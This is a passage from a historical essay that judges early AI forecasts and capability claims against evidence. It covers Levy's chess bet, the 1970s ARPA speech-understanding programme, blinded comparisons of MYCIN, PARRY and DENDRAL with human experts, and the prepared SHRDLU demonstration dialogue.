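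The gap between the six early forecasts and the poll is larger. The forecasts were all under 30 years and the poll's median was 50, a difference of more than twenty years. Even with the lowest estimate of the poll's median, about 42 years, the difference is more than twelve. Correcting for publicity could reasonably add up to ten years to the early forecasts' median horizon, but the founders would still not be typical respondents. They were probably more optimistic than their colleagues, and the attention they received made their optimism look like the view of the whole field.

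Stuart Armstrong, writing for Sotala, had already suggested that mainstream experts were more pessimistic than those who chose to publish a date. He compared the poll with the whole collection of published forecasts, most of them from recent decades. AI Impacts objected that groups making forecasts so far apart in time might differ for many reasons besides the choice to publish. Comparing the poll only with forecasts from before 1980 avoids most of this problem, but leaves very few public statements.

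MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* calls Michie's respondents a more representative sample than those in other surveys, several of which questioned enthusiasts at specialist conferences. That is probably true, although Michie never explained how he chose them. His poll is also much larger than the rest of the early evidence. AI Impacts counted only eleven other forecasts from before 1980, even in the uncleaned collection. Yet under Armstrong's rule for surveys, the opinions of Michie's 63 respondents counted as a single forecast, that of the median expert, and had the same weight as one sentence by Simon.

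If each person is counted once and the six early public forecasters are added to the 63 respondents, 23 of the 69 expected human-level AI within 30 years. The 23 are the six forecasters and the respondents who answered 20 years or less. The median answer is still 50 years. It is fair to say that several of the field's most famous scientists expected human-level AI within a generation and that roughly a quarter of their colleagues in 1972 agreed, but not that AI researchers as a whole expected this.

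## Tests agreed in advance: the chess bet and the speech programme

Most of the forecasts graded so far had no resolution criterion until a later judge chose one. In two cases from this period, the people involved set the criterion in advance. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him within ten years. In 1971 a group of scientists told ARPA, the US defence department's research agency, what a speech-understanding system should be able to do by 1976. Levy indisputably won his bet. One speech system met its targets, but people still disagreed about whether the programme had succeeded.

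### Levy's bet

The bet began at a party during an AI conference in Edinburgh in August 1968. According to Levy and Newborn (1982), in *The Levy Bet*, Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy in a friendly game, and McCarthy remarked that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that none would. McCarthy took half, and Donald Michie took the other half. The stake was large for Levy, who recalls in a chess.com history, *The History of Computer Chess Part 5 Levys Bet*, that he was earning £895 a year.

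Seymour Papert of MIT and Ed Kozdrowicki of the University of California at Davis later joined McCarthy's side. According to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*, the stake doubled to £1,000, while a short biography on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap gives a final total of £1,250. Both figures are probably right, because the two newcomers put up £250 each and Michie later added another £250.

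According to the Chess Programming Wiki, a program had to beat Levy in a tournament match, meaning a series of serious games. For nine years he saw no point in playing one. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him as saying that no program was good enough before 1977. That year he beat Chess 4.5, written at Northwestern University, and the Soviet program Kaissa.

Levy played the deciding match in Toronto in August 1978 against Chess 4.7, running on a CDC Cyber 176, one of the fastest computers of the time. The two sides had agreed on six games. Levy drew the first, won the next two, lost the fourth and won the fifth, which put him ahead by 3½ to 1½ and made the sixth unnecessary.

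### How close the programs came

Chess 4.7's win in the fourth game was the first by a computer against an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, under tournament conditions. At the party, McCarthy had said only that a program would be able to beat Levy. If they had bet on a single game, McCarthy's side would have won at the very end of the ten years, but Levy would presumably have played differently. He chose a risky opening in that game to see whether he could beat the program at the sharp, tactical chess it was good at. In the other games he mostly played quietly and waited for it to make mistakes.

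Chess ratings give a better idea of how close the match was. Under the usual formula, a player rated *d* points below an opponent should average 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points per game. Levy's rating was roughly 2300, and Steve Coles had put the best program of 1972 at 1500. At those ratings, the program would score about one point per hundred games against Levy on average. Chess 4.7 scored 1½ out of five, or 30 percent, which corresponds to a gap of about 150 points. Five games are far too few for a reliable estimate. If Levy had lost one of the three games he won, the score would have been level and the estimated gap zero. But the programs had clearly improved enormously, and someone who knew only that McCarthy's side had lost might have thought they had made no progress.

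Programs were also not about to overtake Levy. If the gap had really shrunk from 800 points to 150 in six years, another year or two at the same pace would have closed it, but his later matches did not follow that trend.

| Year | Opponent | Levy's result | Program's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | Won 3½–1½ | 30% |
| 1984 | Cray Blitz | Won 4–0 | 0% |
| 1989 | Deep Thought | Lost 0–4 | 100% |

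Cray Blitz was the reigning computer champion and probably a stronger player than Chess 4.7, yet it lost every game to Levy. He had spent years studying how programs went wrong, so his matches partly measured how well a specialist could exploit their weaknesses. Deep Thought, built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, was too strong for this approach to work. By then Levy had also largely given up competitive chess.

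McCarthy expected a program to beat Levy within ten years. It took twenty-one, so his forecast was eleven years too early if the 1989 match is the test. But Levy played no comparable match between 1984 and 1989, and a program might have beaten him sooner, so the error is most fairly put at between six and eleven years.

Levy won the bet, but he also made forecasts without betting on them. The biography on PaperBackSwap quotes him writing in 1973 that he would still win if the bet ran another ten years. As far as anyone knows, he was right. In the same passage he was "tempted to speculate" that no program would become an International Master before the turn of the century, and he wrote that an electronic world champion belonged only in science fiction. Programs could not normally earn such titles, but the Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts how Deep Thought and another Carnegie Mellon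 machine, Hitech, had each beaten a respected grandmaster by 1989. Judged by playing strength, Levy's guess about the title was wrong by at least eleven years, as much as McCarthy's forecast was on the least generous reckoning. His claim about a world champion held until Deep Blue's victory in 1997.

The outcome of the bet therefore settled very little about how good programs would eventually become. According to the Computer History Museum, six years after Levy collected his winnings, a panel of experts still could not agree on whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player.

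A win for McCarthy's side would not have settled what chess revealed about intelligence either. Chess 4.7 relied mainly on fast search, as Deep Blue later did. In 1997 McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed much as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race.

### A specification for speech

Lawrence Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office, wanted a machine that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) says his advisers, including Allen Newell and J. C. R. Licklider, persuaded him to settle for 1,000. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to follow this with five more years. He went ahead against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee.

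Newell's study group published its specification in 1971. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, reprint the targets:

- **Speech:** connected sentences, without pauses between the words.
- **Speakers:** many cooperative speakers of General American English, with slight tuning of the system for each.
- **Conditions:** a quiet room and a good microphone.
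- **Vocabulary:** 1,000 slightly selected words.
- **Language:** a "highly artificial syntax" and a highly constrained task.
- **Accuracy:** less than 10 percent semantic error, which means that the system could mishear a word as long as it still understood the request.
- **Speed:** a few times as long as the speech itself lasted, on a machine executing 100 million instructions per second.
- **Date:** a demonstration in 1976, "with a moderate chance of success".

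The group's target for the speech programme was far more exact than most forecasts of the time, but the group didn't specify how many speakers counted as "many" or how many sentences the test should contain. It also put no number on how artificial the syntax could be.

Three organisations reported results for four systems in 1976. Carnegie Mellon built two of them, Harpy and Hearsay-II. The engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman built HWIM, short for "Hear What I Mean", and the System Development Corporation (SDC) built the fourth. All had vocabularies of about 1,000 words. The figures in the table come from a 1979 report on the project, as reproduced by Erman and colleagues. The fourth column gives the branching factor, a rough average of how many different words the grammar allowed at each point in a sentence. The last column gives how many million instructions the computer executed for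 each second of speech. The target works out at about 300.

| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Branching factor | Semantic error | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Harpy made half the errors the specification allowed and used less than a tenth of the computing it allowed. Its speakers sat in a computer terminal room, which was noisier than the specification required. There were only five of them, three men and two women, but the specification asked for "many" speakers without setting a minimum. The speed target assumed a much faster computer than the laboratory's PDP-10, on which Harpy took over a minute to process each second of speech.

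Hearsay-II seems to have met the accuracy target too, but the evidence is thin. Its 9 percent error rate came from two mistakes in 22 test sentences, and a third would have put it over the limit. A system that misunderstood 20 percent of sentences on average, twice the permitted rate, would have about a 15 percent chance of making two mistakes or fewer in a test that short. Reddy reported in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* (1977) that Hearsay-II had a 16 percent error rate on about 100 sentences with Harpy's grammar. He may have used a different version of the system. But these sentences came from its training data, which should have made them easier, so the 9 percent figure was probably lucky.

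Harpy's result is much more solid. It got the meaning of about nine of its 184 sentences wrong, and up to 18 errors would have been acceptable. If its true error rate had been 10 percent, it would have had only about a 1 or 2 percent chance of doing this well.

### How Harpy met the targets

Harpy did most of its work before anyone spoke. A program combined the grammar, the possible pronunciations of every word and rules for how sounds change where words meet into a single network. Every path from start to finish was a permitted sentence with a permitted pronunciation. For the 1,011-word task, the network had 15,000 points and took 13 hours to build.

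Erman and colleagues illustrate the idea with a tiny grammar. Every sentence begins with "please". The next word is "help" or "show", followed by "me" or "us", and a sentence with "show" ends in "everything" or "something". This allows only six sentences. A machine that has recognised "please" only has to decide between "help" and "show", which sound nothing alike.

Harpy divided speech into short segments and processed them in order. It compared each segment with every point in the network that could come next, then dropped all the paths whose total score was well below the best one, a method known as beam search. When one path stood out, few alternatives remained and the search moved quickly, but when several scored about the same, Harpy kept more of them until later sounds distinguished them. It typically had to examine only about 3 percent of the network.

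In Hearsay-II, separate programs for syllables, words and phrases wrote their guesses on a shared "blackboard", where the others could use or reject them. This design was more flexible than Harpy's, and researchers adapted it for problems as different as interpreting images and working out the structure of proteins. But Hearsay-II was slower, so it had to discard possibilities earlier and was more likely to lose the right one. Erman and colleagues, who had built Hearsay-II, also acknowledged that Harpy had better rules for the joins between words and had been tested and tuned much more. They wrote that Harpy was the only system that clearly met the specification. One of them, Raj Reddy, had worked on both systems.

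### Why the grammar mattered

Critics objected that Harpy had an easy task. After any given word, it had to choose among about 33 possibilities on average, or 3 percent of its vocabulary. HWIM, which answered questions about travel budgets, had to choose among 196, so it had roughly 44,000 times as many possible six-word sentences to tell apart. HWIM's 56 percent error rate was still a clear failure by the agreed standard, but these results don't show whether Harpy would have done better on HWIM's task.

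An experiment with Hearsay-II gives a better idea of how much the grammar mattered. Erman and colleagues tested the system on 34 sentences, varying the vocabulary and the grammar. It misunderstood two sentences with 250 words and a tight grammar, four with 1,011 words and a tight grammar, and seven with 250 words and a looser grammar. The numbers are small, and the difference between four and seven could be chance, but loosening the grammar seems to have caused at least as many errors as quadrupling the vocabulary. The study group had specified the size of the vocabulary but left the tightness of the grammar to the builders.

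The difficulty of a test would have been hard to specify. In one experiment, a loose grammar offered fewer choices per word on average than a tight grammar with the full vocabulary. The researchers suggested that most of the choices with the full vocabulary were concentrated in a few places, while the loose grammar spread them more evenly. They also gave one Hearsay-II test an average of either 10 or 40 choices, depending on whether one counted every possible beginning of a sentence or only those in the test. They noted that researchers had no agreed way to adjust for such differences.

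Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist at MIT, reviewed the project for the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America in 1977. He accepted that Harpy had met the targets and took its design seriously as a source of ideas, but stressed that the systems' tasks had differed greatly in difficulty. That seems the right verdict. The specification called for an artificial syntax and a constrained task, so Harpy's builders did not cheat by taking the easiest route the rules allowed. But someone who heard that a computer understood 95 percent of sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary would have imagined a much more capable machine.

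Reddy called the project one of the few cases in AI of a five-year prediction that came true on time and within budget. He led the Carnegie Mellon work and so had an interest in saying this, but he was correct about the timing on the agreed terms. The word "prediction" is slightly too strong, because the study group had promised only a moderate chance of success. ARPA also improved its odds by paying for several attempts. If each of the four systems had had an independent one-in-four chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would have been 68 percent.

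The test also missed the idea that turned out to be the project's most important. In 1974 James Baker, a student at Carnegie Mellon, demonstrated a system called Dragon, which treated speech as a chain of states with a probability for each step. Reddy reports that Dragon got 51 percent of sentences wrong across a range of tasks, compared with 69 percent for Hearsay-I, the laboratory's previous system, but ran five to ten times slower. Harpy's designers borrowed Dragon's single network but left out the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

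Later researchers put the probabilities back. Hidden Markov models, the kind of statistical model Baker had used, dominated speech recognition from the 1980s until neural networks displaced them in the 2010s. Baker and his wife, Janet, founded the company behind the Dragon dictation software of 1997. Its vocabulary of 23,000 words was more than twice what Roberts had originally wanted. A test of finished systems in 1976 could not have shown that Baker's slow, inaccurate program used the approach that would prove better in the long run.

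### What happened to the funding

ARPA ended the programme in 1976 and did not fund the second five years. The National Research Council links this to a dispute over the tests. The planners had not fully worked out the tests at the start, and some researchers, including ARPA managers, believed that the project had missed its objectives. The council's account mistakenly names Hearsay-I instead of Hearsay-II. The council also says that the system SRI and SDC developed together was never tested, although the comparison above includes results from SDC. This is probably because the two halves never ran together, since Erman and colleagues say SRI ran its part only with a simulated word recogniser.

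The project was in trouble well before the test. In April 1975 Licklider, who had returned to run ARPA's computing office, warned the researchers it funded that the agency's new director, George Heilmeier, was criticising the speech programme because no branch of the armed forces was waiting to take over the results. His long message survives in SAILDART (1975), an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. Heilmeier's basic questions about any project were "who in DoD [the Department of Defense] needs it" and whether they would pay for it now. Licklider added that Heilmeier had warmed to speech understanding in the previous few days, provided it had a clear military use.

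A system could meet every target in Newell's specification and still be useless to the military if it needed a large computer, a cooperative speaker and a grammar written for one narrow task. Reddy's figures suggest that much work remained. Even on strings of spoken digits, a much easier task, Harpy got 2 percent of words wrong. The error rate rose to 7 percent when Harpy used the same sound patterns for 20 speakers, and to as much as 11 percent over the telephone. It is unclear how much Heilmeier's doubts and the argument over the tests each contributed to the decision, but a clearer test would not necessarily have saved the programme.

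Work on speech continued. At a meeting in December 1977, Curran said that more than a dozen government agencies were supporting voice technology (Breaux, Curran and Huff, 1977, *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application*). He said total government and industry funding had grown despite the end of ARPA's programme, though the money was moving from basic research towards practical applications. IBM also kept up its own research.

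When DARPA (formerly ARPA) resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the evaluation methods in detail. The agency and the National Bureau of Standards held annual tests on common tasks and materials, so that groups could compare their results directly. The National Research Council credits these tests with spreading the best techniques quickly, but adds that they may have narrowed the range of approaches that people tried. Researchers now had much less reason to dispute who had done best. They could still disagree about whether a good score on a given year's task was what the field most needed, and Baker's early results are a good reason to take that worry seriously.

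## Comparing programs with human experts

The speech researchers could agree on an error rate in advance because everyone knew what each test sentence meant. But doctors who have to treat an infection before they know its cause often disagree about the right drug, so a target of 90 percent correct would mean little. When experts disagree like this, the strongest evidence for a capability claim is a comparison with people on the same task. Between 1969 and 1979, researchers at Stanford compared three programs with people. MYCIN did about as well as specialists in a careful test but never entered routine use. PARRY passed a test that a program giving random replies also passed. DENDRAL did well on a few problems, but people soon credited it with more than those results showed.

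### MYCIN and the infection specialists

MYCIN was an expert system that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections. It asked questions about the patient and applied several hundred if-then rules from specialists, each with a number showing how strongly its evidence supported its conclusion. It then chose drugs to cover all the likely organisms, allowing for factors such as the patient's allergies.

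The team first evaluated MYCIN on blood infections. The results were encouraging but hard to interpret, because the study was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) described a second test, on meningitis, which was blinded and measured how much the specialists disagreed.

A doctor who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis, with no more than three viral cases. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford then prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Five of the eight were faculty specialists in infectious diseases, and the others were a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. All eight could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. The treatment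 the hospital had given served as a tenth set of prescriptions.

The judges were eight specialists from other institutions who had all published on treating meningitis. Each judge wrote their own recommendation for each patient and then rated the ten prescriptions, which came in random order and in a standard format. The judges did not know that a computer had written any of them. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge thought it equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

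| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Share | Cases where most judges approved, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 46 | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
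| Specialist 4 | 44 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% | 1 | 3 |

Independent experts accepted 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions, compared with an average of 55.5 percent for the five Stanford specialists, three of whom were qualified to be judges themselves. Without that comparison, the 65 percent figure might suggest that the program was dangerous. The student came last and the resident near the bottom, which suggests that the ratings measured skill.

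MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. Each patient accounted for eight ratings, so a single different case could have changed the ranking. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but the student's low score may explain much of it. The results support the claim that MYCIN chose drugs for meningitis about as well as Stanford's specialists, but they are not enough to show that it chose better.

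Some of MYCIN's unfavorable ratings also reflected disagreement among the judges. Most judges did not approve its treatment in three cases, all of which it had treated with penicillin alone. In one of these cases, four judges had also chosen penicillin alone. The other four wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and rated MYCIN's answer unacceptable.

The last column of the table depends less on opinion, because the laboratory eventually identified the organisms, but doctors could score well on it by prescribing too much. The hospital's doctors never missed a treatable organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN also never missed a treatable organism, and it prescribed more selectively.

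### Why hospitals did not adopt it

Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) had written that MYCIN was running in a research setting, and that its reliability and effectiveness needed further evaluation before routine use. The meningitis test partly established its reliability, but Yu and colleagues still did not know whether doctors would accept the program, whether it would improve patients' care, what it would cost or what legal problems it would raise. MYCIN never went into routine use, so these questions remained largely unanswered.

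MYCIN faced serious practical obstacles. It ran on a large research computer with no connection to hospital records, so somebody had to type in the patient's details. A consultation could take half an hour or more, and bacterial meningitis can kill within hours. The program also covered only a few kinds of infection, and a doctor with a feverish patient may not know in advance whether the illness is one of them.

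Somebody would also have had to keep MYCIN's rules up to date. Yu and colleagues gave the program's up-to-date knowledge as one reason for its success. For one of the ten patients, the recommended combination of drugs had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals. MYCIN would have lost that advantage within a few years if the specialists had stopped revising the rules. The practical difficulties would probably have kept MYCIN out of clinical use even without the legal worries that popular accounts often blame.

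### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, and his colleagues wrote PARRY to simulate a paranoid patient in an interview by teletype. The program searched each sentence for phrases that it classed as hostile, friendly or neutral, and adjusted three numbers labelled fear, anger and mistrust. It then picked a ready-made reply that suited those numbers and the topic. For example, it classed "You belong in a hospital" as an attempt to subjugate the patient and raised the anger score.

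Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) describe the first formal test in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes*. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real paranoid patient, without being told that one might be a program. They rated how paranoid each seemed, and another 33 psychiatrists did the same from transcripts. Fifteen of the 41 rated PARRY as more paranoid, 20 chose the patient and six gave equal scores. Colby and colleagues took the near-even split as evidence of a good simulation.

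However, they had combined two versions of the program. The strong version had delusions about the Mafia, and the weak one was merely suspicious.

| Version of PARRY | Program more paranoid | Equal | Patient more paranoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Weak | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Both | 15 | 6 | 20 |

The psychiatrists could clearly tell each version from the patients by its degree of paranoia, but the two differences nearly cancelled out when combined. Colby and colleagues reported the separate results and pointed out that changing the program's settings had changed the ratings in the direction they expected. This was an achievement, but it did not show that the program matched the patients.

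*Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes the better-known test. Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts to 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists. Each pair contained one interview with a patient and one with PARRY, and they asked the psychiatrists which was the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 were wrong. Colby and Hilf then put the question to 100 computer scientists, who might be better at recognising a program. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right.

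### What guessing at chance level shows

These scores, 51 and 48 percent, are about what people would get by tossing a coin. An experiment by the same researchers shows that such scores don't prove PARRY understood the interviewers well enough to pass for human.

For *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, Colby and Hilf (1973) built a version of PARRY that chose at random from the same stock of replies, regardless of what the interviewer typed. They paired its transcripts with those of real patients and sent them to 200 psychiatrists. Of the 69 who replied, 34 correctly identified the program and 35 did not, so the random version did as well as PARRY had.

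One reason is that psychiatrists expect paranoid patients to be evasive, so they can mistake a program's failures for symptoms. In an interview from the 1971 test, a psychiatrist asked PARRY whether it had been actively trying to avoid the underworld. It answered that no one had any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed that this did not follow from the question, but thought the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly, an explanation that would not have fit a program imitating a helpful librarian.

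The readers also could not ask their own questions. The interviewers believed they were talking to patients, so they asked about worries and hospital life and did not try to expose a machine. Colby and Hilf admitted in 1972 that PARRY would fail a stricter test in which judges who knew about both psychiatry and computers conducted the interviews themselves. The result for psychiatrists was also imprecise because it was based on only 41 replies. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 36 to 66 percent, so nearly two-thirds of all psychiatrists might have been able to identify the program.

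Detailed ratings were more informative. Colby and Hilf asked another 400 psychiatrists to rate the replies in transcripts for anger, delusions, failure to understand language and other qualities. PARRY seemed angrier, more mistrustful and more suspicious than the patients, but less deluded, and it seemed to understand less. The patients averaged a little over 2 for bizarreness, PARRY about 3.5 and the random version 4.9.

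The psychiatrists who saw the random version's transcripts noticed that its replies were unusually bizarre, yet they could not identify the program, presumably because they could not tell whether a strange reply came from a machine or a very ill person. PARRY scored reliably better than the random version on bizarreness and disordered thought. The difference between the two programs on failure to understand language was small enough to be due to chance. These ratings therefore provide no good evidence that PARRY understood more of what people typed than the random version, which understood nothing.

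Colby and Hilf sensibly concluded that asking people to spot the machine was too coarse a test. They wrote that they had tried it mainly to satisfy the curiosity of colleagues in AI. They did learn from the ratings what to improve, starting with PARRY's comprehension of language.

### DENDRAL and the post-doctoral chemists

DENDRAL worked out a molecule's structure mainly from its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the fragments an instrument breaks the molecule into. It generated the structures that its chemical rules allowed, predicted a spectrum for each, and ranked the structures by how well their predicted spectra matched the real one. Michie wrote in 1973 that the program "now outperforms post-doctoral chemists" on certain classes of compound.

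Michie cited *On Generality and Problem Solving*, a 1971 paper by three of DENDRAL's builders, Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg. They wrote that the program had solved hundreds of problems. They considered it an expert on some families of molecules, even by the standard of the best human performance, but a novice "or worse" on the others, which made up most of chemistry. The rules that made it good at a particular family also let it work up to 30,000 times faster on that family than its general methods allowed.

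Michie's table includes a compound whose atoms could be joined in 14.7 million ways. The program used the mass spectrum to reduce these to about 1.3 million, then used data from a second instrument to reduce them to one. But a chemist who recognised the compound's family could also have ruled out most of the 14.7 million at once, so the table shows that the program's rules worked, not that it was better than a chemist.

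Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum compared a program directly with chemists in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (1969). They gave graduate students and one post-doctoral fellow the same information as the program on what seem to have been only three problems. The program apparently solved the first, on which the fellow came close, and it solved the second, which the fellow missed. The program got the third wrong, while the fellow narrowed the answer to two structures, one of them correct. The program took two to five minutes per problem, and the chemists took 15 to 40.

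Chemists whom Buchanan and colleagues called "admittedly sympathetic" told them that DENDRAL performed as well as graduate students and post-doctoral fellows in its limited field, judging from this "small experiment" and their own experience. By 1973, Michie was using "outperforms" instead of "as well as". The program had improved in the meantime, and he may have known of newer results, but an experiment with one post-doctoral fellow and three problems could not justify the stronger claim.

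Neil Gray, who had written several papers with the project's chemists, later attacked its reputation. In *Dendral and Meta-Dendral* (1987), he argued that the comparisons used unrealistic tasks, because a chemist normally knows a good deal about a compound's source and how it was isolated. Specialists who read the original reports understood this, but other people took the results out of context and described the program as more expert than post-doctoral scientists.

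Gray also disputed claims of widespread use. CONGEN, the part of the system that generated structures, had been available over a computer network for years, but an attempt to trace its use found only about eight applications that cited it. Gray thought it solved a problem that few chemists had. A graduate student studying natural products might find three or four new compounds a year, and working out their structures was the one enjoyable part of the job. Even with CONGEN, the student would need other evidence, such as X-ray crystallography, to prove a structure.

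Buchanan and Lederberg, two of DENDRAL's builders, replied to Gray in *On Gray's Interpretation of the Dendral Project and Programs: Myth or Mythunderstanding?* (1988). Five years later, they and two colleagues largely agreed with him about the program's use. In *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), they called its effect on organic chemistry "quite limited" and thought few chemists knew it existed. They wrote that the full program had rivalled "non-expert chemists" on the classes of compound it covered, a more modest claim than Michie had made for it twenty years earlier.

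They offered ten guesses about why chemists had not taken up the program, including its cost and the time needed to learn it. They also thought it made an important contribution only when it produced roughly a dozen to a hundred candidate structures. With only a few, the chemist could probably have managed alone, and with a thousand, the problem was still almost unsolved. When they ran the program on about a dozen published problems, it often found alternatives that fitted the stated evidence. In all but one case, further data showed that the chemist had been right.

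### Questions to ask about a comparison

Anyone judging these comparisons should first find out who chose the cases and why. Yu and colleagues wanted difficult and varied cases because ordinary patients might not have fully tested either the program or the specialists. That was reasonable for measuring skill, but it doesn't show how much MYCIN would have helped in a normal month, when a resident might have handled most cases well. DENDRAL's problems all involved molecules without rings, the kind it could handle at the time.

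The result of a comparison can also depend on whether the judges knew they were assessing a program. Blinding the judges matters most when the score is a matter of opinion, as it was for MYCIN, because a specialist who knew that a computer had written a prescription might mark it down out of distrust or up out of surprise. It matters less when there is a known right answer, as there was for DENDRAL's molecules. Blinding made PARRY's test easier to pass, because interviewers who didn't know about the program never asked the questions that would have exposed it.

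The human baseline needs as much scrutiny as the program. In all three tests, the experts lacked information they would normally have had. The specialists could not examine the patients, the psychiatrists could not see or hear them, and the chemists did not know where their compounds came from. Giving experts and programs the same information makes the comparison fair, but it can make the experts look worse than they are at work. A very simple program is a useful second baseline, because the chance-level scores in the PARRY test would have looked far more impressive without the random version of PARRY for comparison.

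A narrow task limits what a good result can show. MYCIN's 65 percent applies to choosing drugs for meningitis from a written summary, and does not measure the ability to recognise that a patient has meningitis. Feigenbaum and colleagues were unusually frank that DENDRAL was poor at most of chemistry, but Michie's qualifier "certain classes" was easy to drop when people repeated his claim.

Finally, a judge should ask whether a program that did well in the test was also useful in practice. Suppose a chemist finds four new compounds a year, and a program is excellent on one in five of them. The chemist would need it less than once a year, which hardly justifies learning to use it. PARRY's makers intended it as an explanation of paranoia, so its usefulness would have to be judged differently. In 1971, Colby and colleagues proposed a demanding test, which was to find a way of talking to the program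 that made it less paranoid and then see whether the same treatment helped patients. They acknowledged that they were still some distance from being able to try it.

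## Checking demonstrations against the programs behind them

Few programs of the 1970s were tested as carefully as MYCIN. For most, the evidence was a film, a live demonstration or a printed dialogue that the program's own authors had chosen. In 1977 John McCarthy complained about a summary of AI research that gave each achievement a single paragraph, because readers could not tell which results were solid and which were fakes. Later readers learned more by examining how the programs worked, what their authors had typed in and where the programs broke down.

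### SHRDLU's dialogue

Terry Winograd's thesis on SHRDLU, the MIT program that moved simulated toy blocks, contains a dialogue of more than forty exchanges. The program stacks blocks, counts them and reports which pyramids it has touched. At one point the user repeatedly asks why it did something, and the program prints a series of reasons, each broader than the last, ending with "because you asked me to".

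SHRDLU produced these answers, which look like self-knowledge, by looking up stored goals. It recorded each goal with the larger goal it served, and each "why" made it print the next larger goal. When none remained, it printed the stock phrase about having been asked.

The order "Pick up a big red block" shows how the parts of the program worked together.

1. The grammar identified a command with the verb "pick up". It labelled "a big red block" as the object, made up of an article, two adjectives and a noun.
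2. The program turned the object into a test that something had to be a block, red and big. Because the article was "a", any object that passed would do. "The" would have required the program to settle on one particular object.
3. It turned the command into a goal. The planning part found a block that passed the test and worked out the moves needed to pick it up.
4. It printed "OK".

SHRDLU could also use its knowledge of the scene to settle what a sentence meant. *Visualizing Natural Language Descriptions* (2016) gives the example "Put the red pyramid on the block in the box". This could mean to put the pyramid onto a block that is in the box, or to put a pyramid that is on a block into the box. The program checked whether its world contained exactly one red pyramid. If so, "the red pyramid" was enough to identify it, and the remaining words had to describe where it should go. This was an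 advance on programs that only matched patterns of words.

The method worked because the program had a complete and correct description of everything it could talk about. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) points out that SHRDLU had no outside world to perceive and no other agents to understand, and that no wind-up toy car could race across its table. Its statement that SHRDLU did not learn new words is slightly too harsh. In the dialogue, the user defines a "steeple" as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program then builds one. But it could accept such a definition only if the words in it were already in its vocabulary. The philosopher John Haugeland later imagined offering SHRDLU a squirt gun in trade for a block. It would have replied that it didn't know the word "trade", and any normal explanation of trading would have contained more words outside its vocabulary.

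Even within the blocks world, the dialogue makes the program look more reliable than it was. A program that could handle 90 percent of the sentences people typed would have only about a 1 in 70 chance of getting through forty in a row, so a flawless dialogue of that length suggests either a nearly perfect program or a prepared conversation. In a 1991 interview with the Charles Babbage Institute, Winograd confirmed that it was prepared, saying he had carefully worked through the dialogue "line by line". A new question would probably have got an answer if it was close to one of his in form and content. But he had never tried to make SHRDLU into something other people could sit down and use, and he was under pressure only to produce something he could demonstrate.

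Pronouns show why success with blocks did not carry over to ordinary English. According to *Focusing for Pronoun Resolution in English Discourse*, SHRDLU required a pronoun to agree with its noun in person, number and gender, and Winograd accepted that such rules were not enough. In his own example, which Michie repeated in 1973, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration, either because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated revolution. Both groups are plural, so grammar doesn't show who "they" are, and a reader has to know something about councils and revolutionaries. Michie concluded that the knowledge required covered almost every part of social and political life. *Focusing for Pronoun Resolution* calls SHRDLU's success "illusionary" in many respects. That is a fair judgment of its grasp of English in general, but the program did usually pick the right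 block.

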